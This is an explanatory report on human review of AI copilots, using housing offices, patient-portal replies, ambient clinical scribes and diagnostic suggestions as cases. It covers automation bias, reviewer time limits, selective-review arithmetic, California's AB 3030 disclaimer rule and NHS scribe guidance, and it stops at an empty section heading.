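# Human-in-the-Loop Design for AI Copilots in Government, Healthcare and Enterprise

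## What review, escalation and accountability mean in an AI assistant's workflow

An AI copilot is an assistant that drafts, suggests or summarises for a person who decides what to do with the output. Doctors use copilots to write up notes, civil servants use them to summarise files, and programmers use them to produce code. Most copilots run on a large language model, a system that learns from vast amounts of text to produce text. These models write fluently even when they are wrong, so organisations that deploy them usually require a person to check the output, take over the hard cases and answer for the result. Human-in-the-loop design turns that requirement into a procedure. It specifies who reviews which outputs, how much time and information they have, what triggers escalation to someone more senior, and who is accountable for the outcome.

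The idea of keeping a human in the loop comes from engineering, and health authorities have adopted it. According to BMJ (2026), the US Food and Drug Administration, the European Union and the World Health Organization all recommend that clinicians review and approve AI outputs before they take effect. The phrase "human in the loop" leaves out the details that determine whether this approval protects anyone. They are easiest to find by following one request from start to finish.

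### One request, from question to correction

Suppose a tenant writes to a housing office to ask whether a broken boiler counts as an emergency repair, and the officer on duty opens the message in a copilot. *Design and evaluation of AI copilots* (Furmakiewicz, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes how a shopping assistant at Microsoft processes a request, and most copilots have similar parts. Software called the orchestrator receives the request and passes it to the language model, which returns the name of a search function and the terms to search for. The orchestrator runs the search, here over the repairs policy and the tenant's file, and sends the results back to the model with the original question. The model then writes the draft. In a long exchange, the orchestrator may also shorten the conversation history by dropping the oldest turns or replacing them with a summary.

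An error can enter at any of these steps. The search may return last year's policy, or the dropped turn may be the one in which the tenant mentioned a newborn baby. If the screen shows the officer only a polite paragraph, she can check its tone and grammar, but she can check its accuracy only as far as she already knows the answer.

When an AI assistant drafts a reply to a tenant, the check is a staff member reading the draft and accepting, editing or discarding it. Release is the moment the reply takes effect, which here is when it reaches the tenant. It comes with a sign-off, the recorded act by which a person adopts an AI output as their own. *Institutional Approval Is Not Public Authorization*, a paper on clinical AI, lists what an institution has to define before these steps amount to review: who reviews, when, what information they have, how much room they have for independent judgement,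 what power they have to override or reverse, and how they document the review. The paper also calls for accountability that goes beyond documents, so that patients and clinicians can find out who answers for a decision, ask a human being to reconsider it, understand the reasons and obtain a remedy for avoidable harm. A log with a username and a timestamp helps identify who is answerable but does little for the rest.

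If the reply was wrong, the same team usually has to find and correct the error. *Queue & AI* (Bartolucci and Vivo, 2026) models this problem mathematically. In its illustration, a task takes an hour by hand. With AI, a reviewer spends half an hour on every draft, and 15% of drafts pass review with an error and come back later for repair. The average human time per task falls to about 51 minutes, but at low and moderate workloads cases wait longer than before, because each returned case occupies the team for more than two hours on average. These values were chosen for the model, not measured in an office, but they show why average time per draft is a poor measure of what a copilot saves.

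### Where the person can stand

A person can be placed at four points along this path. One is before release, where an officer has to press "send". This is a human in the loop in the strict sense, because the output takes effect only after a person has acted on it. *AI and Human Oversight* (Kandikatla and Radeljić, 2025), which takes its categories from 2019 EU guidelines, recommends this arrangement for high and medium risks, such as software that picks candidates for a clinical trial.

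An assistant can also work with a human on the loop, meaning that its outputs take effect at once while someone monitors them and can intervene. Kandikatla and Radeljić reserve this arrangement for low risks and give the example of software that processes non-serious side-effect reports and flags the ones it cannot handle. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, point out that people are poorly suited to long periods of passive monitoring. Even an attentive monitor who notices a bad reply ten seconds after it was sent may be too late to prevent a complaint.

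Sampling after release takes less reviewer time. A reviewer reads some of what has already gone out, which is too late to help the tenant unless someone writes to her again, but can still reveal a pattern. *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* suggests that such audits may be enough for administrative tasks, whereas diagnosis and treatment need stronger checks beforehand and a clear escalation procedure.

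Under the fourth arrangement, a person sees a case only on escalation, when it meets a set condition such as a low confidence score, a listed topic or a customer's request for a human. *The AI Act and the MDR post-market requirements for semiautonomous AI SaMD* describes this arrangement for software that reads prostate scans. Uncertain inputs go to manual review. A user who sees a poor image, or an output that does not match the scan, should also send the case to a radiologist and document the reason. The hand-off, when the radiologist takes over, goes badly if the case arrives without its history.

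Escalation also includes reporting recurring errors to people who can change the system. Gaube and colleagues distinguish three kinds of oversight: real-time oversight of single outputs; systemic oversight, by people who watch results in bulk and can retrain or redesign the system; and compliance oversight, by people who enforce rules and contracts. The housing officer who repeatedly corrects the same boiler error needs a way to report it to someone responsible for systemic oversight, or she will have to keep correcting it.

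Review, escalation and accountability get harder when the assistant takes actions, such as booking a plumber, as well as drafting text. *Healthcare Professionals' Perspectives on Agentic Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Work* argues that an overseer may then have to know the system's current state, the actions it has already taken, its next steps and the conditions for stopping it. In the Microsoft design, only the orchestrator can execute a function, so a developer can make it wait for a person's approval before it sends an email or spends money.

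### Why a checker misses things

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it or despite contrary evidence. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes two forms from aviation and monitoring work: people overlook problems the system fails to flag, and they act on its wrong advice. The strength of the bias appears to vary with the task, the interface and whether people must account for their choices.

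Experimenters usually measure people's tendency to act on wrong advice. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), participants made their own identification before seeing an AI's recommendation. The rate at which they abandoned their answer for a wrong one the AI had recommended was 9.0% among the general public and 3.9% among cadets at West Point, the US military academy. Neither figure can safely be applied to copilots, because a reviewer who starts from a finished draft often has no answer of her own to abandon, and the experiment did not measure what people overlook.

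People overlook a larger share of what they are checking for when it is rare. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) reanalyses an experiment in which students sorted images of white blood cells into cancerous and non-cancerous. When one image in ten showed a cancerous cell, students missed 51.1% of the cancerous ones on average, and they missed a smaller share as such cells became more common. In the 10% condition, majority votes among seven students did even worse than individuals, because the students shared a bias and their errors did not cancel out. Sorting cell images is very different from reviewing legal drafts, but if the effect carries over, reviewers would become less vigilant as a copilot improves, which would offset part of the improvement.

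The same researchers found a partial remedy on a commercial labelling platform. They kept the share of cancerous cells at 20% in the ordinary images but raised it to 50% in the images that gave workers feedback, and workers then missed fewer cancerous cells. A manager of a review queue could try the equivalent by planting known errors in the queue.

Time also limits review. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) expresses this limit as V × L ≤ C, where V is the number of outputs, L is the minutes each one needs, and C is the minutes reviewers have. Reviewing a thousand drafts at five minutes each takes about 83 hours. If reviewers don't have enough time, some outputs go unread or all of them are read less carefully. The paper cites evidence from patent offices that examiners who had fewer hours per application after a promotion searched less and granted more patents, of lower average validity.

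Reviewers can leave risky drafts unchecked without being lazy. In the model by Bartolucci and Vivo, a reviewer with a long queue rationally raises the level of suspicion at which she checks a draft, because every minute spent on one draft delays all the others. In one of their calibrations, making risky drafts more common raises that level from an 11% chance of error to 33%. A draft with a 25% chance of being wrong, which she would check when such drafts are scarce, then goes unchecked.

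### Blame without control

When an error gets through, the nearest person tends to take the blame. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who is blamed for a system they barely control. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, the operator absorbs the blame, which protects the technological system's reputation.

Elish's oldest case is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. Operators shut off pumps that were cooling the core because they believed too much water was flowing. The control room had no direct indicator of the cooling water in the steam generator, so they had to infer the level from another tank, which stayed full throughout and misled them. A relief valve had jammed open, and management had tolerated a filter that kept clogging for weeks. Within two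 weeks of the accident, the Los Angeles Times blamed human error in a front-page headline. Elish does not deny that the operators made mistakes, but she argues that the blame stopped with them. She reads the loss of Air France Flight 447 in 2009 in a similar way. A few famous accidents and their press coverage cannot establish how often this happens, but they do show how it happens. The same conditions, such as a display that hides the state of the system and a person with nominal power to intervene, are easy to find in an office.

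Several recent writers on medicine criticise reliance on a human in the loop. Abulibdeh et al. (2026), in *Who's really in the loop?*, call it "symbolic reassurance". The legal scholar W. Nicholson Price II argues that oversight relies too heavily on individual clinicians to vet each recommendation, according to a summary of his article in The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI* (2026). *Beyond Automation* objects to assigning responsibility by putting a human signature at the end of an algorithmic pathway.

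What would make the signature worth something? Davy van de Sande, Nicoleta Economou-Zavlanos and Michel van Genderen answered with four conditions in a 2026 commentary in the journal npj Digital Medicine, which Duke Health's *Meaningful oversight of medical AI beyond human in the loop* sums up. The reviewer needs knowledge of the system, time to assess its outputs, authority to challenge its recommendations and a practical ability to intervene. (Yu (2026), in *Preventive governance for patient-centred medical AI*, gives the commentary's own terms: epistemic capacity, cognitive space, decisional authority and intervention effectiveness.)

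The housing officer has knowledge if she understands that the search sometimes returns old policies and can open the page the draft is based on. She has time if her daily target allows for opening it. She has authority if she can reject a draft without having to justify her output figures to a manager, and the ability to intervene if rejecting it stops the reply from being sent. These four conditions are a workable test for any deployment, whether in a hospital or a software firm, because someone can check each one.

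*Oversight asymmetry in AI-assisted clinical documentation* (Atiku, Olakotan and colleagues, 2026) argues that one serious shortfall can be enough to defeat a review even when the other conditions are met, and that whether a review is adequate depends on the particular reviewer and task. Ten minutes may be enough to review a repairs letter but far too little for a premature baby's discharge summary. The idea comes from 64 Reddit threads, so it remains a proposal for others to test. The paper also cautions that an AI error or a complaint about workload does not by itself prove that oversight has failed.

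### The arithmetic of review

A reviewer can meet all four conditions and still let wrong drafts out. How many depends on a few quantities. Call the error rate e, the share of drafts that are wrong, and the miss rate m, the share of wrong drafts that a reviewer lets through. If somebody reads everything, the share of all drafts that go out wrong is

e × m.

Selective review sends only some drafts to a person. Let c be the share of all errors that land in the reviewer's queue. The errors outside the queue, e × (1 − c), go out unread. Of those inside, the reviewer misses e × c × m. Added together, they come to

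e × (1 − c(1 − m)).

The hypothetical example below compares the two, using assumed numbers chosen to make the trade-off visible. A copilot writes 1,000 drafts, 50 of them wrong, and the office has 1,000 minutes of reviewer time. If the reviewer spends one minute on each draft, they miss two-thirds of the errors. Alternatively, the reviewer can spend five minutes on each of the 200 drafts with the highest risk scores. Those drafts contain 70% of the errors, and the reviewer misses 30% of the errors in them.

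| | Full review | Selective review |
|---|---|---|
| Drafts read | 1,000 | 200 |
| Minutes per draft | 1 | 5 |
| Wrong drafts the reviewer sees | 50 | 35 |
| Wrong drafts caught | about 17 | about 24 |
| Wrong drafts read and missed | about 33 | about 11 |
| Wrong drafts nobody reads | 0 | 15 |
| Wrong drafts released | about 33 | about 26 |

Selective review catches more errors than full review for the same money, even though it leaves 800 drafts unread. This holds only if the risk score places enough of the errors in the review queue. Full review catches a third of all errors, while selective review catches 70% of the errors in its queue. Selective review therefore does worse if the queue holds less than about 48% of all errors (one third divided by 0.7). A queue of 200 drafts drawn at random would hold 20% of the errors and let 43 wrong drafts out.

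The miss rates matter as much. *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems* (2026) assumes, as a deliberate simplification, that reviewers never err. If m were zero in the example, full review would be perfect at one minute a draft, which is absurd. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026), a simulation of checks on US food benefits, allows for failed checks, but the minutes spent on an AI flag affect only the cost, not which errors get corrected.

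Checking surely improves with time, but each extra minute helps less. Bartolucci and Vivo assume that misses fall quickly at first and then level off, because some errors can't be found however long someone reads. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) tested for this levelling off in an AI reviewer, which caught 32% of faulty drafts with one lookup, 48% with three and all of them with nine. Human miss rates need to be measured in each setting. The example's assumption that the slow reader misses 30% of errors is at least not generous to her. If every minute caught a third of the remaining errors, she would miss only 13% after five minutes. She may also benefit from a queue in which 17.5% of drafts contain errors, against 5% of all drafts, since Epping and colleagues found that people miss a smaller share of targets when targets are more common.

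Counting errors gives each one the same weight, though they seldom matter equally. *Risk Is Not Review Value* (2026) argues that a queue should rank drafts by how likely an error is, whether a person can do anything about it, how much harm it could do and how much effort checking takes. A reviewer can leave a draft with a probable typo until after one with an unlikely but dangerous mistake about a gas leak.

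The split also affects accountability, because the reviewer signs the drafts that are more likely to be wrong, even after her review. *Auditing the Judge* (2026) gives the error rate among unread outputs as e × (1 − c) / (1 − b), where b is the share of outputs that someone reviews. In the example, that is 15 wrong drafts in 800, or 1.9%. About 5% of the 200 drafts she signed are still wrong, because her queue contained the worst ones to begin with.

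The office also cannot learn c, the share of errors that the queue holds, from the queue alone, because reviewers who read only the queue never see the 15 errors outside it. Somebody has to read a random sample of the unread drafts. A sample of 100, at five minutes each, would take half of the review time and contain about two wrong drafts if the queue holds 70% of the errors, or about three if it holds only the break-even 48%. The office cannot distinguish a good risk score from a useless one with a single such sample, so it would have to keep sampling for weeks to learn which scheme was better.

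## Patient replies and clinical notes drafted for a clinician to sign

Two kinds of copilot are now common in clinics. One drafts replies to messages sent through a patient portal, the secure website or app where patients ask questions, request refills and follow up on test results. The other, an ambient scribe, records a visit and drafts the clinical note. In both cases, a clinician stays in the loop by reading the draft, editing it if necessary and signing it.

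Hospitals adopted AI-drafted replies because patients were sending more messages. US patients sent an average of 0.99 portal messages each in 2020 and 2.5 in 2025, according to AONL's *Patient portal messages climb, altering care delivery*. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI* (Hu, Guo et al., 2025) notes that answering them often runs past the end of the working day. Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* reports that more than 100 health systems use generative AI to help answer messages.

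### From a patient's message to a signed reply

In the usual design, a language model drafts a reply to a patient's message, and the draft appears below the message in the clinician's inbox. The clinician can start from that draft or from an empty box, then edits the text and sends it under her own name. Some systems also give the model part of the patient's record, such as the last assessment and treatment plan. To check the draft against the full record, the clinician has to open the record herself.

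The clinician also has to decide whether the case needs escalation when she reviews the draft. If a patient describes an emergency and the draft suggests rest and fluids, she has to notice that the patient needs a phone call or an ambulance rather than a reworded reply.

### Twenty physicians and four bad drafts

Joshua Biro and colleagues tested how well physicians do this check in a simulation published in npj Digital Medicine in April 2025. They recruited 20 primary care physicians from 13 clinical sites in the Baltimore-Washington area, according to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*. Each physician edited AI-drafted replies to 18 patient messages before "sending" them. Four of the drafts contained errors, and the researchers checked whether those errors remained after editing.

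Medical Economics lists the four flawed drafts. One misspelled the name of a medication and another gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination. The other two gave routine replies when the patient needed escalation. One missed urgent signs of a possible blood clot, and the other offered general information about stomach viruses to the parent of a child with textbook signs of diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes.

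Each of the four errors was missed by at least 13 of the 20 physicians. On average, a physician missed 66.6% of the erroneous drafts. Five physicians flagged the missed ketoacidosis, and only one dealt with all four errors.

For each draft containing an error, at least 65% of the 20 physicians missed the error, and between 35% and 45% sent the draft unchanged. So at least four physicians edited each of these drafts but left the error in. A hospital that treats edits as evidence of review would have counted those physicians as careful reviewers.

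In a survey afterwards, 95% of the physicians agreed that the drafts were helpful, 90% that they were trustworthy, 80% that they reduced cognitive workload and 75% that they were safe to use. User satisfaction is therefore a poor guide to how many errors users catch. Biro and colleagues suggest that vigilance fell because most of the drafts were fine. They also mention automation bias, fatigue and the tendency to stop looking for other diagnoses once a plausible one appears. These are explanations after the fact, since the experiment was not designed to separate them.

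The experiment was also small. Thirteen misses out of 20 on a single draft are compatible with a true miss rate from about 41% to 85%, and four errors cannot represent all the mistakes a model makes. The patients were fictitious, which may have made the physicians less careful than they would be with people they know, but being in a study may have had the opposite effect. Every message came with a draft, so the experiment can't show how many of these physicians would have missed the ketoacidosis while writing their own reply.

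Clinicians may also miss a larger share of errors when bad drafts are rarer than the 22% in the simulation, just as rare cancer cells were easier to miss in the blood-cell experiment. Hu and colleagues describe a study in which GPT-4 answered 100 hypothetical messages from cancer patients, and about 7% of the drafts posed a risk of severe harm or death. If dangerous drafts are that uncommon in practice, the miss rate for them could be higher than two thirds, but nobody has measured it.

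### How clinicians use the drafts

Outside the simulation, clinicians leave most drafts unused. Garcia, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence–Generated Draft Replies to Patient Inbox Messages*, followed 162 clinicians at Stanford, who used 20% of their drafts on average. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) reports a similar rate, 19.4%, from the audit logs of 75 professionals at a large New York health system. Use there rose from 12% to 20% as the hospital refined its instructions to the model. In another pilot that Hu and colleagues summarise, use rose from 17.5% to 35.8% in a follow-up that added nurses, but clinicians sent only 2.6% of the drafts with little or no editing.

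Low use offers some protection, because clinicians can't be misled by drafts they don't open. The amount of protection depends on why they reject drafts. At Stanford, clinicians complained about tone and relevance as well as accuracy, and a pleasant tone would give them one less reason to reject a dangerous draft. The pilots in the review also ran on GPT-4, which newer models have since surpassed. Clinicians would presumably use better drafts more often and rely on them more.

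The drafts save little or no time. At Stanford, the time clinicians spent reading and writing did not change. *AI-Generated Draft Replies Integrated Into Health Records and Physicians’ Electronic Communication* (Tai-Seale, Baxter and colleagues, 2024) found that physicians in San Diego spent longer reading, replied no faster and sent longer messages. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals*, which covers 35 studies of drafted replies, reports that time savings were inconsistent and that drafts in live pilots almost always needed editing.

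In New York, drafts did cut the turnaround time of messages by 6.76%, or about 20 seconds according to TechTarget's *AI-drafted patient portal messages save 7% on response times*. But the system wrote a draft for every message, and 80% of the messages never got a reply, so there were four surplus drafts for each message that a clinician answered. Spending more than five seconds on each surplus draft would cancel the 20-second saving. The researchers estimate that reading a draft adds 135% to the time it takes to read the patient's message alone.

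The Stanford group found that clinicians using drafts reported significantly lower task load and work exhaustion, even though they saved no measurable time. Editing may simply be less tiring than composing, or clinicians may think less about the patient when they edit. A workload survey cannot distinguish between these explanations.

### How much a clinician would have to change

Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?*, compared AI drafts with what clinicians wrote. The test was offline. The hospital network did not allow the researchers to use their models on live messages, and no clinician edited a draft for a waiting patient. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026), however, presents the work as a study of a portal that uses AI to draft responses, based on 146,000 conversations with 10,105 patients.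 About 144,000 of those conversations were training data, and the researchers built their test sets of 300, 300 and 100 messages from the rest.

For each test message, a judge model goes through the clinician's reply sentence by sentence and looks for matching content in the AI draft. A sentence without a match counts as something the clinician would have to add. Whatever remains unmatched in the draft counts as something she would have to delete. This gives two shares: precision P, the part of the draft that she could keep, and recall R, the part of her own reply that the draft already contains. The score combines them as

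F1 = 2PR / (P + R).

The paper interprets this score as the expected reduction in editing compared with writing from scratch, assuming additions and deletions take equal effort. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored highest, at 0.26, with a prompt that explained what good replies contain. Its precision was 0.20 and its recall 0.43, so the draft contained 43% of what the clinician wanted to say, but the clinician would have had to delete 80% of the draft.

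The best model's score of 0.26 is low, but when the researchers used one clinician's reply as the draft for another, the score was 0.24. Clinicians differ so much in what they tell patients that a colleague's good reply would need about as much rewriting as the best model's. The score therefore measures how well a draft fits a particular writer, and a draft with a low score may be entirely safe.

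The differences in content are more informative about risk. The researchers used a classifier to label the themes in each reply. The table shows the share of replies that contained each theme, for clinicians and for three small models before and after training on examples built around these themes.

| Theme | Clinicians | Models as supplied | Models after theme-based training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about symptoms | 36% | 2% | 29% |
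| Questions about medication | 30% | 5% | 20% |
| Medical assessment | 34% | 89% | 28% |
| Treatment planning | 19% | 82% | 31% |
| Empathy | 85% | 94% | 99% |

The models as supplied tended to answer when a clinician would have asked a question. In Dartmouth's example, a 32-year-old woman taking a drug for acid reflux was worried about constant nausea. The AI draft said that the medication might require some changes to her diet, whereas the physician asked whether she might be pregnant. The ketoacidosis draft in Biro's simulation failed similarly. It explained a stomach virus to a parent who needed a more urgent message. Such errors are hard to catch because every sentence in the draft can be reasonable, and the reviewer has to think of the missing question.

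### Why saving time and checking carefully pull against each other

A clinician writing her own reply must read the message, look up what she needs, decide what to say and type it. With a draft, she types less but reads more. The lookup and the decision take as long as before if she does them properly, because she has to work out the right answer to judge the draft. A careful reviewer therefore saves time only if the typing she avoids takes longer than reading and correcting the draft, which may be the case for a short message about a refill. Tim Burdick, a family physician and co-author of the Dartmouth study, told Dartmouth that physicians he works with save about 25% of their time on shorter messages. He guesses that the benefit is substantial only when a physician edits less than 30% of a draft.

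Reviewers save more time when they skip the decision and ask only whether the draft sounds sensible. That check can take seconds, and most drafts pass it. If a hospital then allows less time for messages because drafts are supposed to be quicker, careful checking becomes harder to fit in.

This makes the live pilots harder to interpret. At Stanford and San Diego, researchers measured time, use and workload, but not how many errors clinicians missed. The longer reading times in San Diego might mean that physicians were checking carefully, or only that they had more text to read. Large savings in a future pilot would be just as ambiguous unless researchers also measured missed errors, for instance by checking a random sample of sent replies against the patients' records.

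Two proposals would ease the conflict. The New York researchers suggest producing drafts only for the kinds of message where clinicians are likely to use them, which would remove many of the surplus drafts. Seegmiller and colleagues raise the possibility of giving clinicians short prompts instead of finished text. A prompt to ask about medication, for example, leaves the decision and the wording to the clinician, so there is no polished answer to approve without checking, but it saves less typing. Neither group has tested whether its idea leads clinicians to catch more errors.

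### California's disclaimer and the incentive to review

In California, a clinician's review can remove the need to label a patient message as AI-generated. Under Assembly Bill 3030, in force since 1 January 2025, health facilities, clinics and physicians' offices that use generative AI for messages about a patient's clinical information must include a disclaimer that AI generated the message and clear instructions for reaching a human (Duane Morris, 2024). Neither is required if a licensed or certified healthcare provider has read and reviewed the message. Morgan Lewis (2024) adds that the review must happen before the message is sent, and that the law does not cover scheduling or billing.

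A clinic can therefore label an AI-drafted message as such or have it reviewed and send it without a label. It has some reason to choose review, because in a survey of 1,455 people that Hu and colleagues describe, respondents preferred AI-drafted replies to human ones but were slightly less satisfied when told that AI was involved. To that extent, the law encourages clinics to have a qualified person review messages before sending them to patients.

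California's exemption from labeling AI-drafted messages gives health providers no reason to ensure that the review is careful. The draft must be "read and reviewed", but there is no minimum time and the reviewer doesn't have to open the patient's record. A ten-second skim qualifies just as a ten-minute check does. If reading a draft before sending it is enough, all the errors that physicians missed in Biro's simulation could have reached Californian patients without a label. Those patients would then have had less reason to question the advice, even though no one after them could notice that it doesn't fit their symptoms.

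The case for exempting reviewed replies from carrying an AI warning depends on reviews working, and the best available test suggests that they often don't. Supporters can argue that patients would probably stop reading the warnings if every message that AI had touched carried one, and that a reply a doctor has properly checked is her own.

Enforcement is unlikely to close the gap. Physicians who break the rule answer to the state's medical boards, and the law lists no specific penalties. A board investigating a complaint would have to find out whether somebody had reviewed the message, but a log would normally record only that somebody had sent it. The exemption does limit who can do the review. TechTarget reports that in New York, drafts allowed more messages to go to support staff. A Californian clinic that did the same would still need the label if the staff member had no licence or certificate.

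### Ambient scribes

An ambient scribe records the clinician's conversation with the patient, transcribes it and uses a language model to draft a clinical note. *For the record*, a review of the technology, says that drafting the note for a 15-minute visit takes about a minute. The clinician then corrects the draft and signs it into the patient's record.

A clinician is better placed to check a drafted note than a drafted portal reply, because she remembers what was said in the appointment and can notice when the note differs. But her memory fades over a day of appointments, and a mistake in a note has longer-lasting consequences than one in a reply to a single patient, because a wrong diagnosis in the record can mislead every clinician who opens it later.

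*Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026) measured errors in drafts at the University of California, Davis. Over two months in 2024, 31 physicians used an AI scribe for 7,545 notes and assessed 356 of the drafts for errors. About 18% left out something the physician would have included, 11.5% contained invented information and 9.3% included or misattributed something by accident. Most errors were minor, but 19 drafts (5.3%) had one that the physician rated as a serious risk to the patient if left uncorrected. One draft included an instruction to start aspirin for ankle pain, which was not the plan, and another wrongly recorded diabetes.

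If the sample was representative, about 400 of the 7,545 drafts had a serious error before review. It is unknown how many of those errors remained after review. The 5.3% includes only errors that physicians noticed. The physicians were volunteers and early adopters who assessed notes from their own visits a median of 3.9 hours afterward, and most assessed fewer notes than the project had asked for.

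Physicians changed anywhere from 1.9% to 69.3% of the words in their drafts, on average. Among the 960 notes with individual data, the median share of words changed was 9%, and physicians signed 14.9% of the notes without edits. A physician may leave a note unedited because the draft was good or because they didn't read it. Taylor and colleagues propose tracking these shares over time, since a rise in unedited notes could be an early sign that physicians have become less vigilant.

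When clinicians do edit, they mostly correct substance. *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?* examined drafts from 200 visits and found that the most common edits concerned lab tests and other orders (40.0%), symptoms (30.3%) and prescriptions (27.3%), and only 7.2% concerned style. In *Clinicians’ rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes*, 30 clinicians in California said they edited to make notes accurate, reduce their legal risk and meet billing standards. These findings suggest that many clinicians take the review seriously, but the findings cover only the errors clinicians corrected, and the errors they missed could be of a different kind.

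Omissions are the errors most likely to remain after review. As *For the record* points out, reviewers have to recognise what is absent with nothing on the page to prompt them. *Evaluating the Usability, Technical Performance, and Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence Scribes* compared six products and found omissions in all of them. Clinicians do repair some. In the 248 notes covered by *Evaluation of an AI Scribe Tool in the Emergency Department*, they added a median of 50 words per note and deleted a median of zero. They may have had little to delete, or they may have been better at remembering what was missing than at spotting what was false.

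*Transforming Cardiology with AI* describes a Dutch-language scribe that turned pantoprazole, a stomach medicine, into "plantenzorg" (plant care), an error that is easy to spot. The same scribe invented the line "Advice: continue chemotherapy" after a patient described a history of cancer. This error is harder to spot because the line is grammatical and medically plausible, and a tired reader could take it for advice from the patient's oncologist.

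*For the record* does cite evidence that review can work very well. In notes produced by automatic speech recognition, human review cut clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8%. But a misheard word often looks wrong on the page, while the fluent text of a language model gives the reviewer fewer visible signs of an error. *From authoring to editing*, a paper on training doctors to use scribes, argues that the published evidence shows neither that reviewers are competent at this task nor that the review takes place.

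Time savings are better documented for AI scribes than for portal replies, but they are still uncertain. *Beyond Time Saved* cites a meta-analysis of 14 studies in which scribes reduced documentation workload by about 0.7 of a standard deviation, though results varied widely and the methods were generally weak. *The Effect of Ambient Artificial Intelligence Documentation on Clinician Workload* compared notes by the same 164 emergency clinicians with and without AI. Median active editing time was about the same, at 19.2 minutes with AI and 18.4 without. Across the network, AI-assisted notes were finished 3.4 to 6 hours earlier because clinicians started on them sooner. That may help review more than saving a few minutes would, since the visit is fresher in the clinician's mind.

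### Who answers for the note in England

England's National Health Service controls scribes mainly through the choice of product. NHS England's *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products* is for organisations that adopt them. A June 2025 notice tells providers not to use tools that fall short of NHS standards, according to a summary by SSLMCs, a body for local medical committees. A scribe that summarises consultations must be registered as a medical device, at least in the lowest risk class, and the provider must assess clinical safety and data protection before deployment. NHS England's staff guidance tells professionals to check whether their organisation has approved the product and which rules apply to its use. Patients need not give explicit consent to a scribe in their own care, but organisations must be open about using one, according to Digital Health's *NHSE publishes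 fresh guidance on safe use of ambient scribes* (2026).

The June 2025 notice places liability for using a non-compliant scribe on the organisation that deploys it or on the individual clinician. A family doctor who installs an unapproved app on her own phone takes on a legal risk that the supplier does not share under this rule. The rule covers the choice of tool and does not settle who is liable when an approved scribe invents a diagnosis and a doctor signs the note. The cardiology paper states that, in the clinic it describes, the clinician remains fully responsible for what she signs.

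Clinicians are responsible for the notes they sign, but they check them very unevenly. *Ambient AI in primary care* surveyed 141 British family doctors who use AI scribes, and 44% said they found errors in 10% to 30% of the documentation. About 41% corrected nearly all of their notes, while 16% corrected a tenth of them or fewer. Half described themselves as "slightly concerned" about the legal risk.

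## Diagnostic suggestions shown to physicians

A doctor can check a drafted note against her memory of the visit, but she can check a suggested diagnosis only against the patient's findings and her own judgment, and she may have opened the software because she was unsure. The suggestion can save her from a mistake or lead her to a wrong answer she would not have reached alone.

Giving physicians access to an accurate model does not by itself make them accurate. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews a randomised trial in which physicians with access to GPT-4 scored 76% on diagnostic reasoning and those without it scored 74%, while the model alone scored 92%. Either the physicians got worse answers from the model than the researchers did, or they did not act on good answers.

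In the best-known study of wrong advice, which predates the use of language models in clinics, Thomas Dratsch and colleagues (2023) showed radiologists mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. Radiologists at every level of experience classified about 80% of the images correctly when the suggestions were correct, but wrong suggestions reduced accuracy to about 20% for the least experienced and about 45% for the most experienced. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a simulation with written breast-imaging cases, found a similar pattern for language models. Senior residents were far less easily swayed than junior ones, though the study had only 20 participants.

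### Training as a safeguard

In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues tested 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training on what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output critically. They recruited the physicians between June and August 2025.

Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. For each case, they could choose whether to open a recommendation from GPT-4o, and they could also use conventional reference sources. The researchers planted errors in three of the six recommendations for 22 physicians, while the other 22 were offered only error-free recommendations. Three physicians who did not know which group each participant was in then scored each answer on the list of possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the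 proposed next steps.

Physicians given error-free advice scored 84.9% on average, and those given flawed advice scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14.0 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from 8.3 to 19.7. Their first-choice diagnosis was correct in 90.5% of cases with error-free advice and 76.1% of cases with flawed advice.

These averages understate the effect of a bad recommendation, because half of the recommendations in the second group were sound. If both groups did equally well on the three cases with sound recommendations, the gap on the other three must have been about 23 points, twice the raw overall gap of 11.6 points. The averages also include physicians who never saw the errors, since NEJM Clinician reports that about 70% of participants in each group consulted ChatGPT.

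Even after 20 hours of training, physicians given flawed advice did not perform as well as those given good advice. The trial cannot show whether the training helped, because every participant had been trained. It also had no group working without AI, so part of the gap may be due to good advice helping the control group rather than flawed advice misleading the others. If the physicians given flawed advice would also have scored 73% unaided, the advice did them no net harm and the training may have worked rather well. Qazi and colleagues attribute the gap to automation bias, which is plausible given the mammogram results, but measuring that bias would have required a third group working without AI.

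Lack of time is a weak explanation for the gap. The physicians averaged 12.5 minutes per case, with no patient waiting and no notes to write. A hospital that relies on a training course to counter its software's errors should expect its physicians to work under less favourable conditions.

### A traffic light beside the advice

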